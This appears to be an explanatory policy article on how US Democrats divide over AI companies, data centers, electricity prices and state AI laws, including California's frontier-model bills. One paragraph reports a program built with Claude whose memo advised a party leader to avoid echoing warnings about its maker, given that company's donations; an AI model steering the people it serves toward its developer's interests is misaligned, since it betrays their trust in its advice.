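# Should the US Democratic Party oppose Big Tech on AI or embrace pro-innovation "abundance"?

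## What do Democrats disagree about when they disagree about AI?

Since 2025, Democratic politicians, donors and allied groups have argued over how government should treat the companies that build artificial intelligence. Some see these companies as a concentration of private power that government should restrain, while others see them as builders whose growth government should speed up and steer. The argument became more consequential on November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. From January 2027 they will decide which AI bills come to a vote, though President Donald Trump, a Republican who has mostly sided with the industry, can veto what they pass.

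"Big Tech" in this debate means the largest technology companies, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Politicians often extend the term to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, younger firms that rely on these larger companies for money and computing power.

### The two positions

Anti-monopoly progressives see concentrated corporate power as the main problem, and antitrust law and regulation as the remedy. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is their best-known advocate in Congress. Under President Joe Biden, Lina Khan acted on this view as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Outside government, the Revolving Door Project tracks officials' ties to corporations. *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, from the advocacy group Demand Progress, presses the party's leaders to defend state AI laws.

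The rival position takes its name from *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Abundance is the view that liberals should remove the rules and procedures that keep the country from building housing, energy and technology. In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, Farrell sees the book as offering a guiding question ("Can we solve our problems with supply?") more than a policy agenda.

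Some tech-friendly Democrats reached similar conclusions by different reasoning. In July 2025 the center-left think tank Third Way published an AI agenda for the party's leaders. Its adviser Mike Sexton explained that many people doubted whether Democrats in Congress knew what they wanted on AI (Jones, *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*, 2025). That same week, the New Democrat Coalition, a group of center-left House members, released an innovation agenda that included tax credits for employers who retrain workers (Axios, *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy*, 2025). The Searchlight Institute, a newer think tank, has argued for lighter regulation. The socialist magazine Jacobin reported in *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) that Searchlight's board includes Simone Coxe, a donor whose family fortune comes largely from investments in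 the chipmaker Nvidia. That connection is a reason to read Searchlight's work carefully, though it doesn't make the work wrong.

The two positions overlap more than their holders usually admit. Warren (2026) said in a speech printed as *Elizabeth Warren's Plan for a Revived Democratic Party*, "When this agenda is about making government more effective, count me in." But she disagreed with abundance advocates about the cause of the problem. She argued that many bad procedures survive because companies profit from them, citing the tax-preparation industry's long fight against free government tax filing. The Revolving Door Project and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, likewise argued in a joint report that abundance "misdiagnoses the causes of scarcity."

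### Four separate questions

A Democrat who calls for "taking on" AI, or for "embracing" it, may be answering any of four questions.

One disagreement is over whether to speed up or slow down the building of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Late in 2025, Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan were trying to attract them. Whitmer promised 2,500 union construction jobs from a single OpenAI project, as Axios reported in *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*. By then Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was calling for a moratorium on new data centers. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, takes a position in between. He told Axios, for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), that a pause would be fine, "but then what?" He wants faster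 permits for energy projects and wants the big companies to pay for the upgrades they need.

Democrats also disagree about whether to break up the companies or tax them. Warren and Khan favor antitrust enforcement, which aims to reduce a company's market power. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposes instead to tax the large firms that gain most from AI and put the money into an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers and infrastructure. The libertarian Reason Foundation noted in *Democrats pivot on AI* that his plan would not directly restrict innovation. Sanders would go further and give the federal government a 50 percent stake in major AI firms, as Mollenkamp reported in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. These remedies conflict because a breakup would probably cut the companies' profits, while a tax or a public stake would leave the companies intact and give the Treasury an interest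 in their growth.

Democrats also disagree about how strictly to regulate AI models and their uses. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, apply to developers and address accidents and catastrophic misuse. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. Rules for uses apply to employers, lenders, landlords or chatbot makers. They address harms such as algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment through automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Representative Ro Khanna, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, has called for a federal AI agency and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, from a neighboring district, is far more wary of regulation. In *Congress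 Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) argued that slowing innovation would let China write the rules, although he also wanted Democrats to prepare for job losses from automation.

Finally, Democrats disagree about whether Congress or the states should write the rules for AI. Federal preemption means a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. A "moratorium on state AI laws" is preemption for a fixed period and is unrelated to a moratorium on data centers. Every Senate Democrat voted against a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, as Semafor noted in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. When the idea returned that November, attached to the annual defense bill, Markey and Warren wrote to fellow Democrats that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate technology and should not suspend state oversight of the companies. In June 2026,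 however, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts co-sponsored a draft federal framework that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reported that the AFL-CIO (the main union federation) and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it.

Few Democrats treat preemption as a matter of principle. Warren says one of her favorite achievements is a law that made hearing aids cheaper by overriding state rules. She and Markey objected to Congress removing state AI laws with little to put in their place. They would find it harder to object if a strong federal law replaced those state laws.

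Individual politicians no longer fit the two camps once the questions are separated. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wants government to make it easier to build apartments and to watch AI developers closely. Mother Jones, in *Scott Wiener Defeated California's NIMBYs. Can He Fix America's Housing Crisis?* (2025), called him "something of a celebrity" among abundance supporters because of his laws to speed up home building. The Abundance Network endorsed him on that record in *Scott Wiener for congress (CA-11)* and credited one of his laws with over 18,000 affordable homes. He also wrote California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI models, after his earlier, stricter bill infuriated the tech industry. CBS News projected in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) that he had won Pelosi's House seat in November 2026.

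Kelly holds a different mix of positions. In *AI for America*, his office's roadmap, he said he wanted to preserve the country's lead in AI, which he credited to a culture of innovation. He would tax the companies that succeed in AI but not break them up. By August 2026 his spokesperson was telling Axios that there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them," and in September he joined the Democrats calling for legislation on AI models.

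The four questions don't capture every motive. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six groups and separates people who worry chiefly about AI safety from the "AI Populists." Both groups want regulation, but safety advocates may care little about who owns a data center, and populists may doubt that an AI catastrophe is the main danger.

### How the dispute arose

For most of the past few decades, Democrats presented themselves as the party of the digital future. Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), traced that image to Al Gore and to Barack Obama's 2007 campaign visit to Google's headquarters.

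Biden's administration only partly broke with it. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government and told federal agencies to address discrimination and other harms. His Justice Department sued Google over advertising technology and Apple over smartphones, and Khan's FTC sued Amazon over online retail. None of those suits concerned AI models. The FTC did open an inquiry in 2024 into large tech companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, but it brought no case. The administration's antitrust record against Big Tech therefore offers little direct evidence about what antitrust law can do to an AI developer.

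In his last week in office, Biden also signed Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for AI data centers if developers supplied clean power. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Developing an AI Action Plan*, urged Trump to replace it with a similar order without the clean-energy and carbon-capture requirements. Klein and Thompson, too, criticize Democrats for adding extra goals to building programs. Biden's policy thus included both positions that Democrats now argue over.

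Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted nine closed forums on AI in the autumn of 2023, with technology executives among the guests. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that proposed at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left committees to draft the rules. Critics on the left had complained while the work was under way. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn't* that relying on audits would leave under-resourced outsiders to police enormous companies. Congress passed no broad AI law before the 2024 election.

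By then some prominent technology investors had moved to Trump. The Bulwark's *Dems to America* attributed this partly to Biden's antitrust cases and his warnings about AI, and described how some Democrats responded to the loss by trying to win the industry back. Liccardo told Axios (2025) that tech leaders remembered Democrats as the party of innovation under Bill Clinton and Obama but felt it had since lost its way. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, blamed heavy regulation and attacks on cryptocurrency, the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2026) reported.

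Warren interprets the same defeat in the opposite way. In a January 2026 speech, she recalled that Hoffman gave $7 million to support Kamala Harris, the Democratic nominee, and then publicly pressed her to fire Khan. Harris did not promise to fire or keep Khan. She also narrowed a plan against price gouging after corporate allies complained, and weeks later she lost to a candidate who talked constantly about prices. Hoffman replied that Warren's politics "shrinks the tent," according to Economic Populist's *Weekly Rewind* (2026). In *Elizabeth Warren's Abundant Mistakes*, the journalist Jonathan Chait (2026) objected to Warren's framing, writing that almost nobody in the party wants to design its message to flatter billionaires.

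Neither account is strong evidence about AI, which was a minor issue in 2024. Hoffman's may explain where some of the money went, but a few hundred investors have too few votes to decide an election. Warren's relies on the loss having followed the retreat, but voters had many other reasons to be angry about prices that year.

Democrats had still not settled on an AI policy in the summer of 2026. In *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, an Axios columnist recalled asking Senator Ed Markey what Democrats would do differently on AI if they won Congress, and Markey answered that they would hold hearings. The party's tone was changing faster than its policy. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported that mentions of technology in social media posts by 21 possible presidential contenders had nearly quadrupled since January. The count came from research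 for Reset Tech, a group that favors regulation, and it measures how much the contenders talk about technology more than where they stand on it. Shapiro's shift is better evidence of a change in position, since by August his administration was attacking "irresponsible" data centers.

### Does abundance imply support for AI?

Critics of abundance say its supporters are promoting the industry's interests, and they can cite the book itself. *Abundance* opens with a scene from a prosperous future in which AI has shortened the working week and everyone shares the profits, because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) quotes the passage and asks how anyone would persuade the companies to hand over the cash. It also collects interviews in which Klein said he wanted to repair a "dysfunctional" relationship between liberals and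 technology. Sanders defends his proposed 50 percent stake on the same ground, that the public's knowledge made AI possible, but his plan includes a mechanism for sharing the profits, which the opening scene of *Abundance* lacks.

The movement's money and institutions provide more evidence. The New Republic, in *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, reported that the Abundance 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing, and that its sponsors included a trade association with funding from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz launched, created a $120 million fund for abundance causes, with half the money from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, lists AI but not public transit among its five core policy areas. That list is stronger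 evidence than the funding, since Open Philanthropy has also been among the largest funders of research on the dangers of AI.

Some abundance supporters want the movement to stay out of AI. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled that when someone asked for the abundance line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Even The New Republic acknowledged that there is "nothing inherent to abundance thought that necessitates AI boosterism."

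That concession seems right, but it creates a problem for abundance supporters. Residents now fight data centers with public hearings, air quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures abundance supporters most often blame for blocking homes and power lines. An abundance Democrat who would weaken these procedures for housing has to say whether to weaken them for data centers too. The theory doesn't settle this, because data centers have gone up quickly under existing rules, which makes them a poor example of a country that cannot build, and in some places they raise the price of land that could hold homes. A supporter could therefore want more power plants and apartments but be unenthusiastic about data centers. Klein has moved toward asking what the building is for. In his May 2026 column in *The New York Times*, he argued that AI will not benefit the public without deliberate investment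 in data, financing and computing power, according to a machine-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026).

### Progressives disagree about using AI at all

The left is also split, over the technology as much as the companies. At an April 2026 conference in Atlanta for organizers who oppose the tech oligarchy, some speakers wanted a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control, and others thought the technology was beyond redemption. Progressives had the same argument that June in Philadelphia at Netroots Nation, a large annual gathering. Jackson (2026), in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*, described a workshop where about half the participants raised their hands to say they used AI regularly, and roughly as many to say it caused more problems than it solved. Vendors were selling AI tools for campaigns, while protesters interrupted a product showcase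 with signs reading "AI don't vote."

The objections were about copyright, energy use, labor and the possibility that staff would lose skills they no longer practiced. The opposing concern was competition with Republicans, whom a study for the American Association of Political Consultants had found to be ahead in adopting AI for campaigns. A few participants proposed small open-source models that a group could run on its own machines with renewable power. This would make campaigns less dependent on Big Tech, but Jackson pointed out that a compromise about tools cannot settle what the party should do about the companies.

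The party's leadership has faced the same difficulty. In November 2026 reporters found that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had used Anthropic's Claude to build a program that tracked colleagues' posts and drafted lines for his boss. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of the program's memos recommended hearings on AI "rather than a bill" and advised Jeffries not to echo a former Anthropic researcher's warnings, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known of the program and had never used its material.

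## Should Democrats restrain the AI companies or help them build?

Democrats who want to restrain AI companies argue that the companies have too much market power, will eliminate jobs, and raise electricity bills with their data centers. Addressing these concerns would take different remedies, only some of which would mean building less.

### Market power

OpenAI turned to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google, for money and rented cloud computing. In January 2025, during Khan's last days as chair, FTC staff published a report on these partnerships. The cloud companies had obtained rights to equity and revenue and some say over the developers' decisions, while the developers had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change providers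 and could give the investors access to a competitor's confidential plans.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that the big technology companies have "bulldozed competition." Her best-known remedy, from her 2019 presidential campaign, would bar a company that runs a large online marketplace from selling on it. By the same logic, a cloud company could not own part of an AI developer that rents its machines. Khan wants enforcers to act before a few companies gain control of the market. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, she warned that a handful of businesses already controlled the computing power and data that AI startups need.

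The best objection is that the partnerships created competition. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI become a serious rival to Google, and Anthropic took money from two companies that compete with each other in cloud computing. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek also matched leading American models with far less computing power. The AI Now Institute replies that cheaper AI increases total demand for computing, which the cloud companies sell, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicting the same. This reply is convincing about cloud computing but less so about AI models, where several developers still compete, so it is a better argument for rules against exclusive cloud contracts than for breaking up the developers.

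Hoffman objected to Khan more broadly, accusing her on CNN in July 2024 of waging war on American business. He sat on Microsoft's board at the time, and Microsoft had recently hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup he had co-founded. Venture investors also have a reason to dislike strict merger enforcement, because selling startups to larger companies is one of the main ways they make money. Founders make money that way too, so strict enforcement could discourage some people from starting companies. But that argument is about mergers and doesn't address the FTC staff's concerns about cloud contracts.

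### Jobs

In May 2026 Sanders told an audience that technology executives were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and robotics, whose function "is to replace human labor." Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* reported the speech alongside two proposals from his allies. Warren had just proposed taxing AI companies and data centers. Khanna's "Work for America" plan would hire one million people for public works and technology training, to safeguard against automation. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, called his plan "way more developed" than Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI. Labor groups criticized that order for doing little more than studying the problem.

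Liccardo counters with studies suggesting that AI will also create millions of jobs. He notes that employers already can't find enough skilled workers (Ford is short 5,000 mechanics), and he would give employers tax credits to train people. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, whose author grew up among furniture and textile workers, offers one reply. Politicians defended the 1990s trade agreements as necessary for competitiveness, but the factories that employed the author's family and neighbors never came back, and new jobs elsewhere did little for the people who had lost the old ones.

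Sanders is describing what investors hope to do, and Liccardo is relying on forecasts, so neither shows how many jobs AI will eliminate. This uncertainty favors a program that Congress could expand or shrink as job losses appear, such as a public hiring plan.

Unions disagree partly because their members face different risks. The building trades gain work from every large project. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, praised Pennsylvania's new data center rules in a statement from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026). He said construction careers, environmental safeguards and affordable energy were all essential and "we do not have to choose among them." The Teamsters represent truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs automation could replace. They have spent years lobbying states to require a trained human in every self-driving truck, and Newsom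 vetoed California's version in 2023 and 2024. A Democrat can satisfy both unions by supporting construction and limiting automation, but the companies pay for the construction partly because they expect to sell automation.

### Electricity bills

The electricity argument has the firmest numbers. Most come from PJM, which runs the power grid for more than 67 million people in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia.

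PJM forecasts how much power its region will need at the busiest hour of a future year and adds a safety margin. It then holds a capacity auction, in which owners of power plants offer to be available that year. (Customers pay separately for the electricity they use.) PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every plant it accepts the same price, which the most expensive accepted offer largely determines. Utilities and other suppliers pay according to their customers' peak use and pass the cost on in monthly bills. When PJM expects new data centers, its forecast rises and it has to accept more expensive offers. It then pays the higher price for all the capacity it buys, including capacity from plants that have run for decades. A household can therefore pay more without using more power, even if the expected data centers are never built.

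Prices rose about ninefold in the 2024 auction. PJM then adopted a price cap, which Energy Central's *PJM's Market Design, Leadership Questioned After Recent Capacity Auction* credits mostly to Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro. All three auctions since then have reached the cap, at $329, $333 and $325 per megawatt per day, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

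Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, or 38 percent (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent. Much of this is for facilities that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that planned facilities accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data center share in the December 2025 auction.

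The effect on a single bill is smaller than these totals may suggest. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent, of PJM's wholesale price from January through July. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay roughly $9 a month for this if its supplier passed on the full cost. The monitor's $10.48 figure excludes any effect on transmission costs or on the price of the electricity itself.

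Opponents of restraint answer that the country should produce more power. Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026) makes this case. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, partly supports it, finding that constraints outside the market were keeping new supply from arriving fast enough. But PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, and customers will pay for the shortage in the meantime. The cap doesn't end the shortage either. PJM (2026) announced that its July auction had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of what reliable service requires.

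The monitor wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centers, so that they pay for the capacity they need. That remedy would protect households and still let companies build. The evidence on electricity therefore supports charging data centers their full costs more than it supports banning them.

### The case for building

Third Way's April 2026 memo, *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI* (Hsie and Whittaker 2026), concedes much of the electricity argument. It calls the impulse toward a moratorium "understandable, but misguided." It recommends faster federal permits, more power from every source, and rules that make data centers pay for the wires and equipment they need. It cites Ohio, where regulators make large data centers pay for 85 percent of the power they say they will need, even if they use less. *Centrist group* (Acharya and Portuondo 2026) reports that Third Way said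 it was "absolutely" aiming the memo at moderate Democrats.

Liccardo would turn that approach into a bargain in which Congress creates a single permitting process for data centers and gives faster approval to companies that build their own power systems or pay for grid improvements. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist sympathetic to abundance, similarly argued on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that AI companies are rich and impatient, so government could let them build sooner if they paid for things the public needs. He also favors some kind of tax on new large users of electricity. He warned that simply capping rates or refusing data centers could discourage the grid investment that clean energy requires.

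The bargain depends on binding terms. Seven of the largest AI companies have signed a pledge to supply or buy new power and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need, but nothing in it is binding, as the Pennsylvania Governor's Office notes in *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026).

Data centers can bring local governments a great deal of revenue. They supply nearly half of the property tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than any other US county, according to *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. R Street adds that the county has some of the lowest property tax rates in Northern Virginia. But few places can expect to match Loudoun, and states often give up other taxes to attract data centers. *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption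 for data centers could cost the state more than $2 billion by mid-2031.

The jobs data centers create are mostly temporary. To meet Pennsylvania's standards, a developer must invest at least $250 million and create at least 200 construction jobs, but only 50 permanent ones. An industry group told WHYY that the industry had "supported" 129,600 jobs in the state in 2024 (*Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*, 2026). Shapiro said in August 2026 that no AI data center was yet operating there, so the total presumably includes older facilities, construction and suppliers.

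Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, makes the argument about China most bluntly, saying that a moratorium "is China First" and that if America does not lead in AI, "we live under China's rules." Hsie and Whittaker make the same case with figures. The Chinese government was on course to invest $56 billion in 2025, and they expected China's top private firms to add $70 billion. But they expect the largest American companies to invest at least $500 billion a year, roughly four times the Chinese total. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that limits in a few states would not end the American lead, although a long national ban might.

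The New Republic calls the China argument unserious, contending that China has the same worries about land and jobs and that many countries are waiting for a credible first step toward governing AI together. It gives no reason to think China would slow down if the United States did. Sanders also wants to work with China on AI safety, and an agreement with China would answer Fetterman better than an American pause would.

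### Do data centers go up anyway?

Critics of abundance say the companies hardly need help, because data centers get built despite the hearings and lawsuits that stop apartment buildings. The number of projects supports their argument. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy — They’re the Future* (2026), an editorial against a moratorium, gives an estimate of about 4,000 data centers in the country, with 3,000 more on the way.

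But local resistance has become much more effective. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a count Brookings cites from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. That was about as many as in all of 2025. More than a hundred communities have adopted moratoriums of their own, according to *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece hostile to the moratoriums.

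Some of those projects might have failed anyway. In Pennsylvania, developers had reportedly proposed more than 100 data centers, but by August 2026 they had applied for state environmental permits for only 20, and five projects had all the permits they needed. The Data Center Watch figure also combines delayed projects with canceled ones, and a delay costs a company less. The critics' claim was a fair description of 2025 but is now too simple. Even so, PJM's shortage suggests that power is the larger obstacle. Abundance supporters have a stronger case for faster approval of power plants and transmission lines than for faster approval of data centers.

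### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would halt construction nationwide of new data centers larger than 20 megawatts until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. A March news report in ArcaMax described these as laws to regulate AI and deal with its energy costs and environmental effects.

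Supporters think the bill's main strength is that its moratorium is open-ended. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" for winning democratic control over AI. There is also a practical reason to act nationally. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that some developers who meet resistance in one place move to a neighboring one with weaker protections, and describes a project that moved from Memphis across the state line.

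An open-ended halt on data center construction would have drawbacks that its sponsors don't emphasize. It would strengthen the large firms that Warren and Khan want to weaken, because companies that already own data centers would keep them while newer rivals could not build any. Making the end of the halt depend on new laws could also fail to get those laws passed, since a lawmaker who simply wanted no more data centers would have a reason to vote against them.

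The New Republic supports a moratorium but says the bill's emphasis on redistribution and climate justice could drive away the rural conservatives who have been winning local fights over water and land. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, reportedly called the plan "idiocy."

### The governors change course

Democratic governors moved toward restraint without going as far as Sanders. In 2025 Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro celebrated $20 billion in data center investment from Amazon. In February 2026 he proposed standards for developers and offered faster permits to those who met them. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write the standards into law, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The state Senate did not act, and Shapiro signed an executive order on August 18.

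The order applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Developers who agree to its standards must supply or buy the power they need, with 10 percent coming from clean, reliable sources within the state at first, rising to 32 percent by 2035. Once these developers have local approval, they can receive state permits one at a time. The standards are optional, although WHYY described them as mandatory. Developers who refuse them can still apply, but they lose the sales tax exemption, and the state will issue no permits until it has received and reviewed every application. The order also bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and removes the projects from the state's fast-track program.

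Shapiro had less authority over household bills. The order directs his energy counsel to press the state's utility commission for rules that would charge data centers for their grid costs and cut their power first in an emergency, but the commission would have to adopt them.

R Street called the order "permitting hell" and a betrayal of abundance, since many in that movement had admired Shapiro for speeding up permits. The criticism is partly right, because Shapiro strengthened the kind of local veto that abundance supporters blame for the housing shortage by putting local approval first for data centers. But he kept the abundance approach for energy, and the same order directs officials to find ways to speed up permits for clean power plants on previously developed land.

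Governor Kathy Hochul of New York went further, imposing a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers by executive order on July 14, 2026 (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Axios wrote that New York "passed" the moratorium, but the legislature had passed a separate bill in June, which was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

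Hochul's order is narrower than the bill. It covers data centers of 50 megawatts or more, while the bill would cover those of 20 or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). State officials will hold back discretionary environmental permits until they finish a study of data centers' effects, which Hochul said would take up to a year. Local governments can still issue their own permits. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts. Hochul also wants the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemption for large data centers.

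Other Democratic governors took different approaches. JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked data centers' tax breaks, which Axios called a stark reversal. Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey signed three bills in July, including one that creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a release from advocates who wanted Hochul to act. Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium. Republicans were acting too. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas froze approvals for data centers seeking to connect to the grid.

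The party's possible presidential candidates were more cautious. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported a moratorium on data centers and Sanders's more radical call for AI executives to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None endorsed halting the technology, and about half did not respond, including Harris, Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported a data center pause. Khanna, who had earlier stopped short of one, now backed it in the swing states of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced data centers on communities. Aides to Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed instead to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs, which Third Way and Liccardo also want.

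## How have Democrats in office regulated AI?

Because Congress has passed no broad AI law, Democratic governors have made most of their party's decisions about regulating AI. Democratic legislatures sent strict AI bills to Gavin Newsom of California, Jared Polis of Colorado and Kathy Hochul of New York, and each state ended up with a milder law. In 2026, Newsom and several other Democrats moved back toward stricter rules.

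### California's two frontier bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

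Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) from the Office of the Governor of California, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it ignored how a model was used and would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions.

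Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts to study the problem. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and protections for whistleblowers, and warned that competition between developers was undermining safety, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

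| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk; be able to shut models down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents to the state |
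| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | No new liability for harm; the attorney general can sue over missing reports, false statements or a broken framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

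Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and its revenue threshold focuses it even more on the biggest companies. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for preventing a disaster, while SB 53 requires them to describe their precautions and follow them. For a company large enough to face SB 53's heaviest duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

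OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025), while Anthropic supported it. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step." Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tech Brew that she didn't expect companies to change much, since many of the largest already published the required information. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), Singer and Phillips-Robins were more positive, because the disclosures would produce evidence useful to policymakers. Ji is probably right about the law's immediate effect, but under SB 53 companies can no longer stop publishing their safety practices when disclosure becomes inconvenient.

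### Newsom's turn in 2026

Unions were the first to press Newsom to go further. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of AI to fire and discipline workers. In February 2026 union leaders told him he would have to do better if he wanted their help in a presidential campaign. Lorena Gonzalez of the state's labor federation doubted that members would "walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs (San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*).

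Newsom first responded with an executive order in May. It directed state agencies to prepare workers and small businesses for disruption and to look for policies that would spread the gains from AI beyond the big technology companies (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026), but it put no new limits on employers.

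In September he signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models. AB 1405 requires the state to create a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because they would create California-only standards while national and international ones were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills.

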